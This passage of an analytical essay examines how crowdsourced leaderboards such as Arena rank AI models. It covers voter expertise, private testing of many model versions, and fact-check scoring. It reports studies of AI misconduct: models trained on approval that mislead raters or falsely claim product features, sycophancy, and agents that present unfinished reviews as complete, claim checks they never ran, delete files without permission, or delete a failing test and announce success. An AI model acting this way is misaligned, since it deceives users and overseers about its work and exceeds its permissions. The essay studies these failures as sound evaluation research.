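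In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts chose the human text 83% of the time and lay readers 44%. After the researchers trained the AI further on particular authors' books, the figures fell to 38% and 31%, narrowing the gap from 39 percentage points to 7. The study suggests that this training removed the clichés and awkward phrases that experts had used to recognise AI writing.

These experts were noticing features of style that other readers missed, not looking past style to check the facts. Style is much of what readers want from fiction, so expertise can make a rater care more about it. The prediction that experts care less about style makes sense only where raters use style to judge something else, such as accuracy.

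Lawyers also reward length, so professional training does not always protect against this preference. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), they generally preferred a verbose version of a legal document to a brief one, but the preference reversed if they thought that an AI had written the verbose version and a person the brief one. Lay people do not always prefer the longer text. In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), they were more willing to act on an AI's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know the source, even though the AI's advice averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170.

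### Votes by profession

Scale AI's chat application offers a larger sample of professionals, who vote on answers to their own questions. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, took users' latest job titles from their résumés and used an AI model to sort them into 12 professions. They tested whether a voter's profession helped predict 108,176 votes, after adjusting for style.

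Votes did differ by profession. If profession made no difference, the test statistic would average 209. It was 393, and also adjusting for the topic of the prompt lowered it to 305, so topic accounts for roughly half of the apparent effect of profession. The rest is very unlikely to be chance, but it may be small, because even a small effect can be statistically significant in such a large sample.

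In 32,535 coding battles, software engineers scored all four versions of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models higher than other users did. Engineers may notice bugs that others miss, but the difference could also come from their questions, since professionals ask about different things even within one topic. Technology professionals asked half of the questions about managing large-scale computing infrastructure, compared with 30% of technology questions overall. Gu and colleagues also found that 61% of medical professionals' questions in their own field were highly difficult, and that the difference in difficulty between experts' and other users' questions was smaller in technology. The analysis does not show whether length or formatting matters less to people voting within their profession.

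Being well educated is a poor substitute for knowing the subject, since a law degree does not help anyone judge a database query. More than half of the users who preferred long answers in Scale AI's study have an advanced or professional degree.

### A representative sample

Leaderboards can also respond to the weaknesses of an open website by recruiting voters who resemble the population. The leaderboard *HUMAINE* (2025) recruited more than 20,000 people in the United States and Britain. It sampled 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and weighted the results to match census data. Participants talked with two anonymous models for at least three turns on a subject of their choice. They then picked an overall winner and compared the models on four qualities, including trust, ethics and safety.

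Opinions of the models differed most between age groups and little between political groups. The sampling therefore matters for whose tastes a ranking represents. It does much less to improve accuracy, because a weighted sample's error-detection rate is the weighted average of the groups' rates. If younger people notice 12% of errors and older people 8%, no weighting can raise the average above 12%. On programming questions, replacing Arena's enthusiasts with a cross-section of the public would probably lower the detection rate.

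The design partly makes up for this by encouraging people to choose subjects from their work, studies or hobbies, which they are more likely to know about. Even so, participants declared the most ties on trust, ethics and safety, and few when they picked an overall winner. *HUMAINE* suggests that the best models may be about equally safe, or that safety was irrelevant to many conversations. Participants may also have been unable to tell which model was more reliable. In any of these cases, they must often have based their confident choice of a winner on something other than trust, ethics and safety.

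### Knowledge, time, task and taste

The task explains much of the difference in how voters treat length, which leaves rather little for voters' knowledge to explain. On Search Arena, the public's length coefficient fell to 0.156 on simple factual questions, barely above SciArena's 0.141. Changing the type of question can therefore reduce the coefficient about as much as moving to SciArena did, although questions about scientific literature call for longer answers than simple factual ones.

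The results for citations are harder to explain by the task alone. A different kind of question might make citations less important, but it would not obviously turn a reward for irrelevant citations into a penalty. SciArena grouped irrelevant citations with contradictory ones, so part of the reversal may come from the contradictory ones. Still, the researchers who voted evidently paid attention to whether the sources fitted.

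That may have taken patience as much as knowledge. Anyone who opens a link can see that a paper is about the wrong subject, but it often takes training to see that a relevant paper doesn't support a technical claim. SciArena's recruits had both the training and a reason to look. An experiment could separate the effects of time and knowledge by giving lay people and experts the same answers, with either thirty seconds or ten minutes to decide. Time would be the main obstacle if lay people given ten minutes voted like the experts, and knowledge would be the main obstacle if the experts already voted differently after thirty seconds.

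Taste accounts for most of the gap between expert and non-expert votes on creative writing, where there are few facts to check. It also accounts for an unknown part of the gap between software engineers and other users. On factual questions, knowledge and time together probably matter more than taste, but nobody can yet reliably measure the effect of either.

Even if expert votes are better, a few of them will hardly change a general ranking. In the earlier example, model B leads by 30 points when voters notice one error in ten. If true experts wrote the 5.5% of prompts that Arena labels as expert and caught every error in the answers, the average detection rate would rise only from 10% to 15%, and B would still lead by 27 points. Experts' knowledge can affect the order only if a leaderboard ranks their votes separately or gives them much more weight.

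## How developers respond to the ranking

The fourth prediction was that developers would move effort towards features voters can see. Outsiders cannot observe how a developer divides its staff and computing power, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from the model versions developers submit and release, from developers' accounts of what went wrong, and from experiments in which researchers trained models on people's approval.

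### Testing many versions in private

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this practice in records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its release of Llama 4, a family of open models, plus another 16 on Arena's vision leaderboard. Google had 10 private versions, and academic labs had none.

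Arena published scores only for models that became public, so a developer could test 27 versions, release the one with the highest score and leave the other 26 scores unpublished. Arena at first replied that it publishes only the released model's score. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this did not address the problem. He was right, because a developer can choose which model to release after seeing the scores.

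Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since several of Singh's co-authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to developers. LMArena denied any favouritism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for.

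### How luck raises the best score

Suppose a developer submits two identical versions, and chance makes each score either 11 points too high or 11 points too low, with equal probability. Both scores are too low only one time in four, so the higher score is too high three times in four. On average it exceeds the true value by

0.75 × 11 − 0.25 × 11 = 5.5 points,

although neither version is better than the other.

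Real errors follow a bell curve. For a model that wins about half its battles, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is roughly 173.7 × 2/√n points, where n is the number of votes. That is 11 points for 1,000 votes and about 6 for 3,000. The table shows how far the highest-scoring of several equally good versions would score above their true level.

| Versions tested | Expected gain in standard errors | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
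|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues published much larger estimates from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while their fuller account gives about 50 points from 20. The first figure would require the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second only about 27. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

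Singh and colleagues also ran a live test, submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, which is true, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. But this doesn't refute the researchers' argument, because a developer who releases the higher-scoring copy benefits from that luck. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097. Chance would rarely produce a gap that wide, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring one.

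The advantage from luck shrinks as people vote on the released model. If the best of 27 equally good versions keeps its 1,000 test votes and collects 3,000 new ones, its expected advantage falls from 22 points to about 5. Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a privately tested model's score stays "preliminary" until enough fresh votes come in. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by permanently publishing every tested version's score and limiting each developer to perhaps three versions at a time. Arena still allows several versions and shares private test results only with the developer.

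### What fresh votes cannot correct

LMArena argues that any substantial gain that remains must come from a better model, and that it is good to help developers find their best one. In a statement quoted by the technology news site The Decoder, it said that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This defence is reasonable for qualities that voters can judge, but for credence attributes, which they cannot judge, the version they prefer may not be the best.

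The vote model shows how large the difference could be. Suppose 27 versions vary in attractiveness with a standard deviation of 17 points. Their accuracy varies independently, by enough to produce the same spread in scores if voters noticed every error. Suppose also that there are enough votes to make luck negligible. If voters notice one error in ten, the highest-scoring version will on average be 2 standard deviations more attractive than the typical version but only 0.2 standard deviations more accurate. If voters noticed every error, it would on average be 1.4 standard deviations better on both.

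So private testing would still slightly favour accuracy in this example, but it would work against accuracy if the changes that made a version attractive also introduced errors. Singh and colleagues say that developers usually compromise across many evaluations when choosing a final version, though a clear lead on a leaderboard like Arena can tip the decision.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. The launch announcement, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, credited an "experimental chat version" with 1,417 points on the leaderboard. That score put Maverick in second place, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. But people who downloaded Maverick got a different version. When Arena added that version to the leaderboard, it came 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model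 falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

In the more than 2,000 battles that Arena published, the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). Judging by the style coefficients, the length probably helped it far more than the emoticons did.

Arena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 model was a "customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta had labelled the model "Experimental", and heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions. Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many different versions.

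In the garage model, this was close to overcharging, because Meta advertised the score of one version and supplied another. The fall from second to 32nd shows that voters liked one version much more than the other, but it doesn't show which was more accurate.

Arena said it would update its policies. Its current rules require a developer who wants an early score to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. This makes the treatment more observable, because readers have better reason to believe that a score belongs to the model they can use. But a developer can still tune a model to win votes, as long as it submits and releases the same version.

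### Training on Arena's questions

Private testing also provides data, because Arena shares the conversations with the developer. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from the site. The conversations help a developer prepare, since people often ask the same questions. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month.

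To see how much such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different mixtures of training data. They compared the copies with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
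| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copy trained on the most Arena data won more than twice as often on ArenaHard as the copy trained on none, but scored no higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Singh and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model had adapted to one test without improving in general. LMArena objected that an AI model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment did not measure human votes. The MMLU result could also have a more innocent explanation, since a short round of training on conversations mostly teaches a model how to answer and is unlikely to add much general knowledge. The experiment shows that a developer can improve its results on Arena-style prompts without making its model more knowledgeable, but not that real developers have neglected knowledge to do so.

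### Training on people's approval

Votes affect a model most directly when they become the reward in its training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes models more correct or only more convincing. They trained small language models, now several generations old, on two tasks. One was to answer questions about long passages and argue for the answer, and the other was to write programs.

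For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers to such questions and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, modelled on how people had checked programs in a pilot study. They then hired people to judge answers from before and after training. The 35 readers had three minutes for each answer, while the 10 student programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups were paid more for correct judgements.

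| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On reading, false approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points with the task-specific reward and by 23.5 with the Arena reward. On programming, they rose by 18.3. Correctness barely improved. Each reading question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have led readers to approve half of the wrong ones, but they approved more than half of the wrong answers produced after training.

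The raters still made an effort, and the programmers among them spent slightly longer on the later programs, an average of 558 seconds instead of 540. But wrong programs had become more tangled and often passed every test the raters wrote. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less, so readers lost one of their few warning signs. In the vote model, this means that training had lowered the detection rate.

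### The dispute over the experiment

The reading result now looks much less secure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), examined the code and found that it cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length. In 86% to 88% of examples, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the passage at all. Under these conditions, a model can learn to sound convincing but can't learn to answer correctly.

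They repeated the training with the Arena-based reward, but gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had fallen in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, and the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human trial.

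Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time cannot check long articles either. They added that cutting long texts is common in training. The first point is a good one for credence goods, since a reward model that never sees the passage is a reasonable stand-in for a voter who never opens the source. But a language model that cannot itself read the passage could not give an honest, well-founded answer even if the reward favoured one.

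The 24-point figure is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary training. The repeat experiment suggests that training on human preferences can improve accuracy when the model and its judge both have the evidence. It can't show whose access mattered more, because Chandna and colleagues restored the passage to both at once.

In a separate experiment, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied an AI shopping assistant that could look up products' features, while the customer could see only their prices. They compared a small Llama model before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often the model claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted.

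| What the assistant could see | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to estimate what the model "believed". It had not become much more confused about the facts, but its claims no longer matched them closely. This is stronger evidence than the reading experiment provides that rewarding approval can produce false claims, because the assistant could have told the truth in the last row.

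The design is still an extreme case, since commercial developers do not train only for immediate satisfaction. A missing feature is also an experience attribute, so a rating given a week after the purchase might have been lower because of the false claim. Arena users usually vote too early to discover such errors through experience.

Training on preferences sometimes favours the truth. Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the average score was higher for answers that agreed with the mistake than for answers that corrected it. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers made agreement with the mistake more common on these prompts, but less common on the rest, which were the majority.

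### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o showed the same kind of problem in a commercial product. The company finished releasing the update to ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, so the ratings may not have been the main cause. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called the use of thumbs-up data "risky" because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

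Before OpenAI approved the update, its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It went ahead because of the users' positive response, despite the testers' concerns, and later called that decision wrong.

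These ratings came from ChatGPT, not Arena, so the case is not evidence about Arena votes in particular. It does show that quick approval from ordinary users can mislead a large developer that also has experts, evaluations and other rewards. The problem became clear within days, probably because flattery is easy to recognise once people compare conversations. A slightly higher rate of wrong dates or dosages might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

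### Intent and selection

Maverick is the best evidence that a developer deliberately pursued votes. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. But his remark is about how Meta presented its results, and it doesn't suggest that anyone wanted the model to give false answers.

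The other cases don't require such intent. Wen and colleagues did not tell their models to mislead anyone, and OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy. In both cases, training made answers that earned approval more common, regardless of why they earned it. Private testing falls in between, because the developer deliberately picks the version with the most votes but may not know why voters preferred it.

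A rule against special versions would have kept the experimental Maverick off the leaderboard, but it would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI released the same version that its test users had liked. Preventing that kind of failure requires a reward or a test that can detect the problem.

### Pressure towards accuracy

Developers have other reasons to make their models accurate. OpenAI lists correctness among the rewards it uses in training. After the failed update, it also promised to treat hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests look good. The promise is a company's statement about its own plans, and finding out whether models' claims have become more accurate would require fact-checking them.

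Paying customers should also help, at least where they can test the work. A company that uses a model to process thousands of invoices will notice when the totals are wrong, and it can switch to a competitor. Someone who pays for a chatbot and asks about an unfamiliar illness also has a reason to care about accuracy, but she can't judge it much better than an Arena voter can.

Accuracy benchmarks reward qualities that such customers cannot see, because someone has already worked out the correct answers. When Meta launched Llama 4, it boasted of results on many benchmarks besides Arena, so a high Arena ranking was clearly not the company's only aim. But LeCun's account suggests that a developer can also make these benchmark results look better by choosing a different version of its model for each test.

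Making a model more accurate can also limit the harm from training on votes. In Shapira and colleagues' training formula, suppose β times the difference in reward is 0.2. A model that endorses a user's mistake half the time will do so about 55% of the time after training, while one that endorses it 2% of the time will reach only about 2.4%. When a model already answers a question reliably, there is little error for the reward to amplify. This protection is much weaker on obscure questions, because the model is more likely to be unsure of the answer and few voters can tell when it is wrong.

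## Checking claims and adding the result to the ranking

A leaderboard can make up for what its voters don't know by having someone else check the facts. On 14 July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking for its text and search leaderboards that combines votes with the results of fact checks on a sample of battles.

### How Arena checks a battle

Arena samples battles at random. It splits each answer into individual claims and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. For example, it would keep a claim about the US president's age but drop an opinion on how well the president is doing the job. AI agents then search for evidence on each claim and estimate the probability that it is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of verified claims, so that about 80% of the claims with a probability of 0.8 should be true.

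Next, Arena averages the probabilities for each answer. If the averages are t_A and t_B, then

result for A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t_A − t_B) / T)).

Equal averages give 0.5, which is a tie, and a wider gap brings the result closer to 1 or 0. The temperature T determines how wide the gap must be to count as a clear win. Arena sets T so that the results of the checks vary as much as the votes do.

In the cooked rice example, the short answer makes one claim, that rice keeps for four days, and the agents might give it a probability of 0.97. The long answer makes five claims. The agents might give its ten-day figure 0.05 and its four true remarks about storage containers 0.95 each, for an average of 0.77. The gap between the two answers is then 0.20. With an assumed temperature of 0.1, the short answer gets 0.88 of a win, even if the voter chose the long one.

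Many answers contain nothing to check, and Arena has separate rules for them.

| Checkable claims | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| In both answers | Depends on the gap between the averages |
| In one answer, and true on the whole | Tie |
| In one answer, and false on the whole | That answer loses |
| In neither answer | None, though the vote still counts |

An answer without claims can therefore never lose a check. Suppose 80% of one model's claims are true and 90% of its opponent's are. The weaker model's result is 0.27 if both make claims, but 0.5 if it makes none. Arena relies on voters to penalize answers without claims, and they probably do, since a voter can easily see that one answer says much less than the other.

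### One score from votes and checks

Arena fits a single score for each model to both kinds of result. As in any Bradley-Terry fit, the scores predict a probability p that A beats B. The loss measures how badly that prediction matches the result y, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a defeat and something in between for a tie or a check:

loss = −[y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)].

The fit looks for the scores that make this total as small as possible:

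total loss = (1 − w) × loss on votes + w × loss on checks + a small penalty.

Here w is the factuality weight, which Arena sets at 25%, and the penalty discourages extreme scores. Each loss has to be an average per battle, because otherwise the millions of votes would outweigh the much smaller number of checks.

With only two models, and ignoring the penalty, the best prediction is a weighted average of the two kinds of result. Suppose every battle resembles the one about rice, and the model that gives the short answer wins 40% of the votes. On votes alone it trails by 70 points. Adding the checks gives

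p = 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.88 = 0.52,

which puts it ahead by 14.

Real models differ much less consistently. In the earlier vote model, B is wrong in 30% of its answers and A in 15%, but B leads by 30 points because voters notice only one error in ten. Suppose each answer makes five claims, a wrong answer contains one false claim, and the agents catch every false claim. A then wins the checks in 25.5% of battles, B wins them in 10.5%, and the rest are ties. If the checks have a weight of 25%, B's lead falls to 12 points, and A would draw level at a weight of about 43%. The temperature matters little here, because B would still lead by 9 points even if any gap between the averages counted as an outright win.

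Arena expects that at a weight of 25%, models that are not factual will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard". That is too strong if it includes models like B, which still ranks above its rival despite being wrong twice as often. Losing 18 points would still matter a great deal near the top of the board, where neighbouring models are often only a few points apart.

### What the checks found

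By the launch, Arena had checked more than two million claims.

| | Text | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Battles checked | About 130,000 | About 40,000 |
| Claims checked | Over 1.3 million | Over 700,000 |
| Battles with a checkable claim | 76% | 88% |
| Average claims per answer | 5 | Nearly 10 |
| Claims that were true | 87% | 89% |

These averages imply about 0.65 false claims per text answer and about one per search answer, even though a slightly higher share of the claims in search answers are true. The extra errors may come from harder prompts rather than from searching, because Arena sends prompts that probably need the web to the search leaderboard.

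Accuracy varied modestly by subject. Claims about mathematics were the most accurate, and claims about law and government were the least. Claims about software, medicine and science were reasonably accurate.

As the factuality weight rises, OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models gain points or stay level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models lose points or stay level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fall sharply. Most open models also fall, though Mistral Medium 3.5 and a preview of Tencent's Hy3 do not.

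Most of the models that voters rank highest lose points, but this alone is weak evidence that voters reward falsehood. Adding almost any measure with little connection to votes, such as skill at chess, would also lower their scores, because a model at the top of one ranking is exceptional at what that ranking measures and usually less exceptional at other things. The differences between developers are more informative because they appear across several models from the same company and look similar on both leaderboards.

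These shifts support the fifth prediction, that exposing errors would change the order of the models. They also suggest that the votes had not already captured most of what the checks measure.

The most relevant result for the third prediction is Arena's finding that the two scores are positively but weakly correlated. General ability should raise both scores, which inflates their correlation, so the weak correlation supports the prediction more strongly than it first appears to.

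But the correlation may be weak partly for reasons other than voters misjudging facts. A model that makes few claims, all of them safe, scores well on the checks and badly with voters, even if the voters judge every fact correctly. The correlation also covers questions that voters could have answered themselves. A better test would take battles in which the two answers have similar lengths and numbers of claims, and count how often voters chose the more accurate one. Arena's checked battles could be used for this.

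The checks also provide evidence about whether developers have neglected accuracy. Voters' ratings of new models have risen over time for nearly every company, but Arena found that only OpenAI had also improved steadily in factuality. SpaceXAI's recent models have improved too, after its Grok 4.1 series did much worse than an earlier Grok 4. Google's most factual models were still the Gemini 2.5 series, which is several generations old. The fourth prediction would lead us to expect this pattern from most developers, but it may also arise because newer models attempt more difficult claims.

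After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination as grounds for blocking a launch. Its improvement is consistent with that promise, but the promise may not have caused it.

### What an average leaves out

The average gives every claim the same weight. In the answer about rice, the ten-day figure could make someone ill, but it counts no more than a remark about lids. A developer can exploit this by adding true but trivial claims, in which case the checks would reward overtreatment. If the long answer contained 19 true remarks instead of four, its average would rise from 0.77 to about 0.91, and the short answer's result would fall from 0.88 to 0.66.

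Arena could weight claims by importance. If the ten-day figure counted five times as much as each remark, the average for the original long answer would drop to 0.45. But someone would then have to decide which claims are important, and that depends on what the user plans to do with the answer.

Claim checking also can't find what an answer omits. The earlier answer about two medicines, which described drowsiness but left out a dangerous effect on the heart, could get a perfect score because every sentence is true. Failing to detect this kind of undertreatment is probably the method's most serious gap. Voters may notice the omission, but only when the other answer mentions the danger.

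Checking can also be too strict. Arena calls its checking "very pedantic" and gives this as a reason for keeping the weight well below 100%. If one answer gives a lot of useful information, 90% of it true, and another gives very little, all of it true, the second would win the check. Most people would prefer the first unless the stakes were very high.

A checker can get even simple facts wrong. The Eiffel Tower's official height has been 330 metres since 2022, when it got a new antenna, but Arena's help page gives the statement that it is 330 metres tall as an example of incorrect information. Many older web pages still give 324, and an agent that relied on them would mark a correct answer as false.

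Checking is also expensive. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that verifying false articles with AI agents cost 3 to 169 times as much as generating them, and that the agents could not settle some claims without experts or unpublished data. A leaderboard can afford to check only a sample, but this matters less for a ranking than for an individual reader. Random errors by the agents mostly average out over thousands of battles, but errors that consistently favour one developer's models bias the ranking.

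At launch, the factuality ranking was an optional setting that readers had to find under the leaderboard's filters. Developers presumably care most about the ranking that customers and journalists see first, so an optional one gives them much less reason to improve factuality. The factuality ranking could still become the default, as style control did.

### AI judges and their own answers

Since AI agents do the checking, their biases matter too. In September, Arena (2026) reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans prefer those responses. For example, if voters chose a model's answers in 40% of battles, the model would choose them in 68% when acting as the judge.

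When the judge disagrees with the voters, the judge may be right, since voters miss errors too. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) compared judges' choices with objectively correct answers and found that much of the stronger models' preference for their own work was justified. But models also sometimes preferred their own answers when those were wrong. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they were more likely to prefer their own answer. Reasoning at length before giving a verdict reduced the problem.

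AI judges also share some of voters' preference for style. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five somewhat older models and found that style was their largest bias, mostly a preference for formatted text over plain prose. The Llama and Gemini judges preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o showed little preference about length. Asking an AI model which of two answers is better would therefore bring back much of the problem that claim checking is meant to solve.

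Arena's method should suffer less from these biases because the agents judge individual claims, without the headings that surround them in the full answer. The main remaining danger is that a checker makes the same mistake as the model it checks and doesn't search thoroughly enough to discover it. Arena uses several checkers for each claim, which helps most if they come from different developers, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

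The same concern applies to AutoEval, which Arena (2026) introduced in July to rate new models while human votes accumulate. If automatic ratings are designed to predict votes, even accurate ones will reproduce the voters' blind spots.

### Scoring agents by what happens in the session

A web search can't show whether a model ran the tests it says it ran. Arena's factuality ranking leaves out such claims, but for agents they are often the ones that matter most. Arena says the agents on its platform write roughly 1,000 lines of code in a coding session. Few users are likely to read all of it, so users have to take the agent's word for much of the work.

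Agent Arena, the site's leaderboard for agents, does not ask people to compare two answers. It gives each session a randomly drawn model and measures what happens. A model's score on each measure, or signal, is

average result with this model − average result with all models.

If users confirm success in 60% of one model's tasks and the average for all models is 52%, the model scores +8 points. Models are assigned to users at random, so a model cannot score well merely because users choose it for easier tasks. The leaderboard began with five signals.

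| Signal | What counts in the agent's favour | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on a task is "approve" | User |
| Praise or complaint | The user praises the work more than they complain | User |
| Steerability | The user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it | User |
| Command errors | The agent recovers quickly when a command fails | Record of the session |
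| Invented tools | The agent never calls a tool that does not exist | Record of the session |

The first three signals improve on an ordinary vote because they capture some experience attributes, as the user has often had a chance to try the result. But they don't show whether the agent did everything it claimed. Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a job undone and present it as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who believes the bluff will click "approve", and the agent's score will rise. The last two signals don't depend on what the user notices, but they cover only a narrow set of technical failures.

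Arena revised its signals in November 2026. Its *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November, covered 69 models and more than a million sessions. The signals it lists are task completion, praise or complaint, steerability and the reliability of commands. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index by 107 points but came second on task completion, eight points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5, so much of its overall lead must come from the other signals.

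In October, Arena also introduced an Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations did better than older ones. But even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't. Claiming checks that were never run is overcharging in nearly its original sense, like a mechanic billing for a cooler he never fitted.

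### Comparing the agent's report with the record

The most detailed evidence on such claims comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026). The researchers planted defects in collections of files, then asked agents built on 12 AI models to review the files, for example to audit the security of a billing service, and to report how they had scoped the review. They compared each agent's report with the record of which files it had opened.

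A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
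| Skipped files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |

Among the incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading because the agent either claimed to have finished or did not say that it hadn't. This share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

The agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, partly because many of these runs involved a difficult review of mathematical proofs. But their users knew that someone should look at the remaining files, while a user who is falsely told that the review is complete gets no such warning. She also can't learn much from the findings, since a report that lists no defects could mean that the files are sound or that the agent never opened them.

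This is the case economists have in mind when they discuss observable treatment. Smyth and colleagues did not need to know whether a report's conclusions were right to show that the agent had not done the work. They suggest that training may encourage the behaviour, because a grader who sees only the final report may rate an honest account of partial work below a false account of complete work, but they did not test this explanation.

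OpenAI had earlier tried to stop its o3 model from making false claims by giving it impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate to helper agents, the agents covered more files, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were misleading, depending on the model.

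These rates are probably much too high for everyday work. The researchers used only five reviews, which they made long and demanding because shorter ones did not reliably produce overclaiming. Severe cases seem to be far less common in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used an AI judge to check about 8,400 real coding sessions for agents that oversold their success. It found severe cases in 1.8% of sessions in a public dataset and 0.1% of those at Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it could not convert, then announced that it had converted the set.

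The two studies are hard to reconcile because Zhang counted as severe only cases that were blatant or had serious consequences. An agent that skipped three of 50 files without saying so would count as misleading in the first study, but probably not as severe in the second.

### Judging software by using it

A record of the agent's work shows what it did but not whether the result is good. A judge can find out whether a website or game is good by trying it. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a study partly by Arena's staff, AI agents clicked through applications and passed the screenshots to an AI judge.

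The judge was tested on user complaints about games, such as a character falling through platforms. Each complaint was turned into a requirement, and a person verified the results. The judge was then asked whether a given version of the game met each requirement.

| | Reading the code | Also playing the game |
|---|---|---|
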